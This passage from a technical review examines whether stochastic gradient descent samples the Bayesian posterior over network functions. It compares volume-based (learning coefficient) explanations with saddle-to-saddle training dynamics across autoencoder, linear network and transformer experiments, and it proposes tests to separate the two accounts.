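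The two methods found largely the same functions. A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under each method, and their probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, for an LSTM (a network that reads text in order) on film reviews, and for several variants of SGD. Changing the architecture shifted both distributions in the same way. For example, adding a layer that keeps only the strongest signal in each patch of an image made the best function they found more probable under both.

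Mingard and colleagues conclude that the architecture is the main source of the bias and that the optimiser makes second-order differences. The evidence supports this for wide networks with plenty of data, but the test is easier to pass than the figure of 10³⁰ makes it seem. Mingard and colleagues also report that each test image had its own probability of error and that errors were roughly independent across images, so a function's probability is roughly a product of 100 factors, one for each image. Two learners that make most of their errors on the same few images will therefore give similar probabilities to all the common functions, even if they differ in other ways.

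The distributions also differ in their tails. The 913 functions that SGD and the posterior had in common made up 99.96% of the posterior's probability but only 97.70% of SGD's. About 23,000 of the million SGD runs therefore ended in functions that never appeared among the million posterior samples. If the two distributions were the same, their shares of unshared functions would be about equal, but SGD's was more than 50 times as large.

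The *neural tangent kernel*, a theory of gradient descent in very wide networks, matched SGD less well than the posterior did. The functions it produced accounted for only 65.8% of SGD's probability, although its average error was 1.69%. The theory assumes infinite width and an infinitely small learning rate, and Mingard and colleagues suspect that the learning rate assumption causes the mismatch. If they are right, finite steps make SGD more like the posterior.

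The largest limitation is that the comparison uses an infinite-width posterior. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that Wenzel and colleagues found bigger differences between Bayesian and trained networks in 2020, when they used Monte Carlo sampling at finite width. In the infinite-width posterior, the probabilities of functions that fit the training data come from the prior over functions, so the comparison tests prior mass and provides little evidence about whether SGD weighs regions by λ.

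### Guessing weights until they fit

Random guessing can sample from the posterior of a finite network without using a Gaussian process. In 2023, Chiang and colleagues drew weights at random, kept the networks that made no training errors, and compared them with networks trained by SGD. At similar values of a rescaled loss, the two groups had similar test errors. They concluded that good solutions fill more of weight space than bad ones, and that the optimiser matters much less. *Neural Redshift* reports that the result holds with a different loss function but not with an architecture that lacks the usual simplicity bias, and so attributes the result to the architecture.

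Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of the agreement between SGD and guessing to starting weights that were too large for SGD. Chiang and colleagues had drawn every starting weight uniformly between −1 and 1. Weights that large make a network very confident as soon as it fits the training data, so the gradients become tiny and SGD practically stops. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 small convolutional networks to tell 0s from 7s using 16 images. With the original starting weights, accuracy on new images was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guessing. With a standard starting scale, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%, while guessing's stayed about the same because rescaling a layer of this ReLU network doesn't change its classifications.

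They also started SGD from networks found by guessing, which already fitted all the training images. SGD improved almost all of these networks, which ended up much like those trained from an ordinary start. SGD therefore moves on from a typical network that fits the data to one with larger margins, meaning that the training images lie farther from the boundary between the classes.

However, guessing differs slightly from sampling the posterior of singular learning theory. Guessing accepts every network with no training errors, whereas a posterior based on log-probabilities gives more weight to confident networks. With 16 images, a network that is almost certain of every answer can get up to 2¹⁶ (65,536) times the weight of one that barely gets them right. Under the wide prior, most accepted networks are already confident, so this weighting would change little. It could matter more under a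 narrower prior, but the experiment doesn't show how a log-probability posterior would score there.

Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the networks. Wider networks generalised better after SGD, but guessed networks hardly improved with width, and the chance that random weights fitted the data stayed the same. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Extra depth made the guessed networks generalise worse, and the SGD-trained ones either got worse too or stayed about the same, so Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. These effects may depend on the task. In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, typical networks classified points on spirals better as they got deeper.

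In the Wang–Landau experiments of Pakman and colleagues, trained networks outperformed typical ones by the most when data were scarcest. The results also suggest that this advantage doesn't come from noise, because full-batch training, which has no batch noise, beat small-batch training in 16 of the 18 combinations of network, dataset and sample size. Small-batch training therefore ended up closer to the typical networks, as it would if noise pushed training towards the posterior. This evidence is only suggestive, because many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The weights could also take only two values, and both methods used Adam, which adjusts step sizes in its own way.

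### When training memorises instead

The contrast is sharper for modular addition. The commenter who stressed the difference between SGD and sampling argued that this difference is needed to explain why networks sometimes memorise sums when a general solution exists. Skalse answered that the memorising solution has some posterior probability, so training should find it occasionally, and asked whether training found it much more often than the theory predicted.

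Recent work suggests that trained networks can differ from posterior samples for a long stretch of training. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) summarises measurements in which general solutions occupy far more volume than memorising ones. Yet networks trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam that also shrinks the weights, typically spend a long time in a low-entropy region where they generalise poorly. The posterior therefore predicts the outcome poorly if we stop training there, but much better after the network groks.

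In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024), every network trained with regularisation eventually generalised on modular arithmetic, while networks trained without it tended to keep memorising indefinitely. The unregularised networks' failure to generalise is weaker evidence against the Bayesian account than it seems, because a penalty on squared weights has the same effect on the loss as a Gaussian prior. Training without the penalty therefore leaves out a term that the posterior contains.

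Networks can still differ from typical posterior samples after they have learned the rule. In the forgetting experiment from *The Grokked Illusion*, high-entropy networks kept about 95% accuracy on modular addition after memorising new, noisy data, while those trained with AdamW fell to about 75%. The high-entropy networks also had a higher *effective rank*, meaning their weight matrices acted along more independent directions. If low rank counts as simplicity, AdamW found simpler solutions than entropy alone would produce, so part of the simplicity bias in this task would come from the optimiser.

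### SGD as diffusion through a degenerate landscape

The 2017 analysis of constant-rate SGD assumes that minima are quadratic bowls, so it leaves out degenerate ones. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, try to include them. They start from how far the weights travel. In ordinary diffusion, the distance from the start grows like the square root of time, but late in training the weights of real networks spread more slowly. Hennick and De Baerdemacker compare this to diffusion through a porous material, in which λ describes how much low-loss space surrounds a point. A second number, the *spectral dimension* d_s, describes how quickly SGD spreads through that space. The distance travelled by time t should then follow

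R(t) ∝ t^(d_s/2λ).

Where λ is roughly constant, they derive a steady state proportional to exp(−L_n(w)/D), so D acts as an effective temperature. They approximate it by

D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s),

where ξ is the length scale over which they average the landscape. Raising this distribution to the power nD and multiplying by the prior gives the posterior. On their account, SGD samples a distorted posterior, and the distortion depends on how easily SGD can move through each region.

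They tested the distance rule on small language models and image networks. Straight lines on a logarithmic plot fitted the distances with R² of at least 0.98 for all six models in their table. But they calculate d_s from the slope of the line and the estimate λ-hat, so any power law would satisfy the rule for some value of d_s. They also predict that d_s is never larger than λ. Given how they calculate d_s, this only means that the slope is at most ½, which is the slow spreading they set out to explain. The fits therefore show that a power law describes the movement, but not that degeneracy causes it.

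Hennick and De Baerdemacker's comparison with a posterior is more informative. They trained many copies of a small network on "moons", a standard set of points that form two interlocking crescents, and grouped the solutions into clusters. They used Langevin sampling to estimate the posterior probability of each cluster. SGD's solutions were concentrated at lower values of λ-hat, as the theory predicts, but SGD reached one cluster more often than its posterior probability implied. Correcting for the effective temperature with ξ = 0.5 made the two distributions almost match, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009.

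The match is less impressive than that number suggests, because they chose the values of ξ that brought the theory's predictions closest to SGD's actual distribution. They also derive the steady state only for a region where D is constant, which doesn't determine the odds between clusters with different λ. A lower λ gives a larger D, as they claim, only when ξ is greater than 1. At ξ = 0.5, lowering λ/d_s from 1.5 to 1 lowers D from 2 to 1, so SGD would be colder in the more degenerate region.

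Hennick and De Baerdemacker acknowledge that their theory doesn't fully cover Adam and similar optimisers, and that SGD may never reach a steady state. The experiment still shows that the most common solutions under uncorrected SGD can differ from those under the posterior, even in a small network on an easy task.

### Steering training with λ

A more demanding test is to change λ and see whether SGD responds. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tried this with transformers that classify strings of brackets. Two algorithms classify the training data perfectly. Nested checks that every bracket closes in the right order, while Equal-Count checks only that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones, so they disagree about strings such as "())(". Since both fit the training data equally well, the posterior should favour the one with the lower λ.

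Wang and Murfet shift the balance between two solutions by giving some training examples more weight. They first estimate how each example affects the degeneracy of each solution by sampling network parameters near the solution and measuring how the example's loss varies with the overall loss. They then reweight the examples roughly in proportion to the difference in this effect between the two solutions, to raise λ for the unwanted one. The examples that matter most are strings that are almost nested or have almost equal bracket counts.

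Retraining networks on the modified data shifted the share that learned each algorithm. The same mathematics also made it possible to change how a small language model learned its *induction circuit*, a mechanism for continuing repeated patterns in text. Giving some tokens more weight made the circuit form earlier, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented it.

Wang and Murfet assume that SGD finds the solutions the posterior favours. They call this a hypothesis, not a theorem, and count their results as further evidence for it. They intervene by reweighting the data, which is better evidence than a correlation between λ-hat and something else that changes during training. But reweighting also changes the gradients from the first step, so one algorithm could form sooner for reasons unrelated to volume.

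The mixture of algorithms is also hard to explain if SGD samples the posterior and the difference in λ is large. If the two solutions differed by 1 in λ and had the same constant terms, 50,000 samples would give posterior odds of 50,000 to 1, and nearly every run should find the same algorithm. A difference of 0.2 would give odds of only about 9 to 1. Sampling the posterior on the original and reweighted data, and comparing each algorithm's share with its share of SGD runs, would show whether SGD matches the posterior's odds or only shifts in the same direction when the data are reweighted.

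## Could training dynamics produce the same pattern without entropy?

As a network trains, its loss often stays almost level for a long time, drops suddenly and then levels off again. In small networks, λ-hat tends to jump upwards at each drop. A posterior changes similarly as the sample size grows, moving from degenerate solutions that fit badly to less degenerate ones that fit well. But gradient descent can produce the same steps in loss and λ-hat without any noise, and entropy then plays no part in them. The similarity is therefore not enough to show that training also trades energy against entropy.

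### Staircases in the toy autoencoder

Chen and colleagues used SGD to train the same six-input autoencoder whose posterior they had sampled. They gave it 1,000 training samples in batches of 20 and ran it for 4,500 epochs (passes through the training set), or 225,000 steps. They started each run at a 4-gon, with a little random noise added to the weights, so that it would pass through solutions with high loss. In another 400 runs, they started from samples of the posterior at n = 100 and trained for 5,000 epochs.

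The loss levelled off at values that matched the polygons and their variants. In some variants, a corner is "dead", meaning its bias is so negative that the network always outputs zero for that input. The longest sequence of transitions began at a 4-gon with one dead corner, then passed through a 4-gon with four working corners, the 5-gon, and the 5-gon with a positive sixth bias. The 4-gon with four working corners has a loss of about 0.104 and a λ of about 5, so it fits worse than either 5-gon but is more degenerate. Other runs only moved between variants of the 4-gon. Every transition lowered the loss and raised λ-hat.

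Most of the 30 random seeds in the first experiment produced no transition. For the most degenerate 4-gons, λ-hat was sometimes negative, which a true learning coefficient can't be, although Chen and colleagues think the estimates still rank the solutions correctly. No run moved from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, the clearest transition in the posterior. Chen and colleagues suggest the two regions may be far apart or separated by a high barrier, so SGD rarely makes the move.

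### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Chen and colleagues propose that each transition in training has a "Bayesian antecedent", meaning that at some sample size the posterior switches between the same two phases in the same direction. Their free energy formula predicts such a sample size for most of the transitions they observed. For two transitions between very degenerate 4-gons, it predicts a sample size so small that they call the analysis inconclusive.

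The hypothesis has a weak point, which is that it treats training time as if it were sample size. The posterior switches because n grows, but these runs used the same 1,000 samples from the first step to the last, so their posterior never changed. SGD didn't follow that posterior's preferences either. At n = 1,000, the formula gives the 6-gon about 1,700 times the posterior weight of the 5-gon, yet SGD never moved there. SGD did move from the plain 5-gon to the one with a positive sixth bias, although the formula puts that switch at about 1,600 samples and favours the plain 5-gon by about 30 to 1 at n = 1,000. (This second gap is only 3.4 nats, and the constants missing from the formula could close it.)

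The hypothesis is also easy to satisfy. If a transition lowers the loss and raises λ, the free energies of the two phases will nearly always cross at some n, unless the constants prevent it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the main obstacle to an antecedent would be a fall in λ during the transition. The evidence for the hypothesis is therefore mostly that λ-hat rises when the loss falls, and any other explanation of that pattern would fit the evidence just as well.

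### Learning one mode at a time

Chen and colleagues mention a possible source of such an explanation. Without its ReLU, their autoencoder would be a linear network, and researchers have long used *saddle points* to explain the staircases of linear networks. At a saddle point, the slope of the loss is zero, but the loss still falls in some directions.

In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved the training dynamics of a network that multiplies its input by a matrix A and then by a matrix B. Their solution is for uncorrelated inputs with unit variance and for *gradient flow*, the limit of full-batch gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The target is a matrix, which is a sum of *modes*. Each mode maps one input direction to one output direction with a strength s, which is a singular value of the target matrix.

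If the weights start small and aligned with the modes, each mode develops independently. Let a be its strength in the first layer and b its strength in the second, so that the network reproduces the mode with strength ab. The mode contributes ½(s − ab)² to the loss, and gradient flow gives

da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab).

If a and b start equal, they stay equal, and their product u = ab obeys

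du/dt = 2u(s − u).

While u is tiny, it grows exponentially at the rate 2s, and it levels off as it approaches s. Starting from u₀, it reaches half its final strength at time

t = (1/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1).

Apart from the logarithm, this time is inversely proportional to the mode's strength. With u₀ = 10⁻⁶ and three modes, the loss starts at 0.656 and falls as follows.

| Strength s | Time to reach half strength | Loss after learning this mode |
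|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 0.156 |
| 0.5 | 13.1 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 | 24.9 | 0 |

At t = 10, the network has learned 99.8% of the first mode, 4% of the second and less than 0.1% of the third. It almost computes the best rank-one approximation to the target, which is a saddle point of the loss. Later it passes close to the best rank-two approximation. Its rank grows one step at a time, so simpler (lower-rank) maps come first. The equations include no noise, no temperature and no count of the weight settings that compute each map.

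The aligned start simplifies the analysis, but Saxe and colleagues found that the same curves closely matched simulations from small random weights. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) proves the stepwise pattern in the limit where the starting weights approach zero. If we measure time in units of log(1/ρ), where ρ is the scale of the starting weights, a mode of strength σ switches on at time 1/(2σ). The theory is less complete for deeper linear networks. According to *The Accuracy Well* (2026), Jacot and colleagues worked out the escape from the first saddle in 2021 but only conjectured the sequence that follows.

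### Beyond linear networks

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends the account to ReLU, convolutional and attention networks. It measures simplicity by the number of *effective units* a function needs. The units are hidden neurons in a fully connected network, filters in a convolutional one and attention heads in a transformer. For a ReLU network with one input, fewer units means fewer kinks in the function's graph.

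Their argument starts from a narrow network that has reached its best solution. We can copy this solution into a wider network by duplicating a unit and dividing its output weight between the copies, or by adding a unit with zero weights. The gradient of the loss is still zero, but the wider network can usually do better, so the point is typically a saddle. Two units with identical weights have identical gradients, so under gradient flow they stay identical and the network keeps behaving like a narrower one. These are the same redundant units that lower λ, so the saddles on the training path are also degenerate.

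A real network doesn't start with identical units, so something else has to make it behave like a narrow one. In linear networks, the data cause this, because the strongest mode outgrows the rest in every unit at once. In a simplified form of attention, the random initialization causes it. Each weight grows roughly according to dv/dt = v², so the largest pulls further and further ahead of the others. If one unit's weight starts at 0.01 and another's at 0.008, the second has only reached about 0.04 when the first reaches 1.

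Zhang and colleagues confirmed in simulations that these two mechanisms respond differently to changes in the network and data. Extra width hardly affected the linear networks but shortened the plateaus in the attention model, because drawing more random starting values leaves smaller gaps between the largest ones. Giving all modes equal strength removed the intermediate plateaus in the linear networks but not in the attention model.

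Zhang and colleagues' analysis of how training moves between saddles covers only two-layer networks, and parts of it are heuristic. For deep networks, they rely on simulations and a conjecture. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, prove a weaker result about the first step. Along the best direction of escape from zero, the largest singular value of layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times any other, a factor of 2 at layer 16. Zhang and colleagues also expect the staircase to fail in general for tanh networks. Small tanh weights do grow along a single direction at first, but nothing then holds the network near a one-unit solution. Because λ rose most clearly with the number of units a target needs in tanh networks, they are a good place to look for a difference between the two accounts.

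*Spectral bias*, the tendency to learn slowly varying functions first, can arise without saddles. In the infinite-width limit, where a network behaves like a linear model, training shrinks each component of the error at a fixed rate set by the starting weights and the inputs. If one component has a rate of 1 and another a rate of 0.01, the network learns 99% of the first by time 4.6 and 99% of the second by time 460. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) notes that common architectures strongly favour simple functions in this limit. λ stays the same during training, as in any linear model with fixed inputs.

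### Why λ rises under both accounts

In a narrow linear network, λ tends to rise with the rank of the target. If the network learns one mode at a time, λ therefore rises as the loss falls, even under noiseless gradient flow. Someone who saw only the loss falling in steps and λ rising in steps could mistake this for a trade-off between energy and entropy.

The estimates should show the rise. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, found that λ-hat matched the exact theory in linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. They measured it at minima, but a plateau is usually near a saddle, where λ isn't strictly defined. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, argue that in practice λ-hat is insensitive to weak patterns in the data, so it describes the loss surface of a simplified dataset without them. If the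 same holds on a linear network's plateau, λ-hat there should be close to λ for a target containing only the modes learned so far.

The two accounts make different predictions for wide linear networks, where λ is the same for every rank and so gives the posterior no preference for low rank. Yet Zhang and colleagues saw the usual steps in linear networks with 100 hidden units and three modes. (The estimate λ-hat might still rise, since it depends on the volume at a finite scale.) So learning low-rank maps first doesn't require λ to rise with rank. We can't assume the same of other networks, though. According to *From Global to Local* (2025), linear networks don't show the full degeneracy possible in other models.

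The accounts also predict different spacing between the steps. Under gradient flow, halving a mode's strength s roughly doubles the time it takes to learn. For a posterior with unit noise, leaving out the mode raises the loss by s²/2 nats per sample, so halving s quadruples the value of n/log n at which the posterior switches to including the mode, if Δλ stays the same. Plotting switching times against mode strengths would therefore distinguish the accounts better than plotting λ-hat against loss.

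### A general solution that gives way to a special one

The strongest evidence for the trade-off in transformers comes from *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025). Carroll and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of 16 pairs, each with an input x and an output y. The input is eight numbers, and y is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The weights are the sequence's "task", which the network has to infer from the earlier pairs. The tasks come from a fixed list of M tasks. Carroll and colleagues varied M from 1 to 32,768 and also trained a network with unlimited tasks.

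A network can either memorise the list of tasks and identify the current one, or use *ridge regression*, a standard method that works for any task. Memorising gives a lower loss on the training distribution for any finite M, but fails on new tasks.

The transformers had two layers and 2.65 million parameters, and were trained for 150,000 steps with 1,024 sequences per step. With up to 128 training tasks, they ended close to the memorising solution, and with 362 or more they ended close to ridge regression. Between 16 and 128 tasks, they first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it, so their performance on new tasks improved and then worsened. The turning point came after about 2,600 steps with 16 tasks and 14,700 steps with 128.

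Carroll and colleagues explain this by a balance between loss and λ that shifts during training. Ridge regression has the higher loss but, for intermediate M, the lower λ, so training should favour it early but not later. Their measurements roughly fit this explanation. As M rose, the gap in loss shrank, and λ-hat for the memorising networks rose past the value for ridge regression at about the point where the detour appeared. However, λ-hat unexpectedly stopped rising once M exceeded 32, which may mean that the networks memorised incompletely.

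Each training step here uses new sequences, so training time does count samples. But the timing doesn't fit a posterior that updates on all of them. After four examples, a network that has memorised the 128 tasks can usually tell which one it faces, while ridge regression has no information about four of the eight directions, which adds about 4 to its squared error. Averaged over all positions, the memorising solution's squared error is lower by roughly 1. If we use the average squared error as the energy, as Carroll and colleagues do, and λ differs by 500 between the two solutions, the posterior would switch to memorising at about 4,000 sequences, or four training steps. The network with M = 128 turned towards memorising at about 15 million sequences. To match that, λ would have to differ by about 900,000, and it can't exceed 1.3 million in this network.

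The delay more likely comes from the time gradient descent needs to build each solution. Carroll and colleagues describe a 2024 model of a related task, by Nguyen and Reddy, in which networks learn to use examples in the sequence faster than they memorise. Carroll and colleagues' own claim is qualitative. They think training follows some unknown principle, distinct from the Bayesian rule, in which loss and λ are major factors.

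They also point to two results that the rule doesn't explain. A posterior should always move away from ridge regression eventually, but the networks trained on many tasks never did. This could reflect limited capacity, too little training or a real difference between SGD and Bayesian updating. Grokking goes the other way, towards *lower* λ, which the trade-off between loss and λ doesn't explain unless other terms in the free energy matter.

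### Tests that would separate the accounts

Researchers could test this by training the toy autoencoder to convergence on 300 and on 3,000 samples, starting from the same initial weights. Its posterior is known to switch from the 5-gon to the 6-gon between 600 and 700 samples. If training follows the posterior, far more runs should end at the 6-gon with 3,000 samples. If only the dynamics matter, the share of runs ending there should barely change, because the data contain no label noise and extra samples hardly alter the loss surface. Even then, entropy could still matter at SGD's own temperature, so the researchers would also need to vary the learning rate and batch size.

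**Varying the initial scale** can help distinguish the two accounts. With the prior held fixed, the posterior doesn't depend on where training starts, but the saddle-to-saddle dynamics depend on it heavily. In the three-mode example, raising u₀ from 10⁻⁶ to 0.01 moves the half-strength times to 2.3, 3.9 and 6.4, so close together that the steps overlap. Zhang and colleagues found the same overlap in simulations of linear and attention networks, although at intermediate scales the networks still learned roughly in order of complexity. The overlap favours the dynamical account for those networks. The equivalent experiment on Carroll and colleagues' transformers would show whether the detour through ridge regression also depends on the initial scale.

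One test is to remove the gradient noise and see whether the steps remain. Linear networks largely pass this test, since their steps appear under gradient flow, which has no noise. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) instead added the noise of SGD. Five modes in a six-layer network still appeared in order of strength, but more slowly. Their theory explains why the noise matters so little. In a two-layer network without label noise, the noise in a mode is largest when the network has learned half of the mode and vanishes when it has learned none or all of it, so it is weakest on the plateaus. The paper also cites experiments by Vyas and colleagues in which convolutional networks and transformers trained on fresh data reached the same solution after a noisy start as with low noise throughout. Training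 the toy autoencoder on full batches from the same 4-gons would show whether it needs noise to leave each plateau.

Training for much longer with added noise could help distinguish the effects of entropy from those of training dynamics. Gradient flow can never raise the loss, whereas a system at a fixed temperature sometimes moves to a worse-fitting solution because that solution has more volume. In the autoencoder, an experimenter could start at the 6-gon and add Langevin noise at a temperature of 1/300, where simpler polygons have higher posterior probability. Given enough time, the network should fall back to one of them, with the loss rising and λ falling. The main open question is whether SGD's own noise can do the same. None of the transitions that Chen and colleagues saw went in that direction, and in Corlouer and colleagues' model without label noise, SGD's noise dies out once the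 network has learned every mode.

A drift towards simpler solutions during long, noisy training wouldn't establish the trade-off either. Corlouer and colleagues describe a 2023 result by Wang and Jacot for deep linear networks, in which SGD's noise never moves the weights from lower to higher rank, while Langevin noise sometimes does. A process that moves only one way can favour simple functions without trading volume against fit. To detect the trade-off, an experiment would have to start some networks at the degenerate solution and others at the better-fitting one, then check whether both groups end up with the same proportion of networks at each solution.
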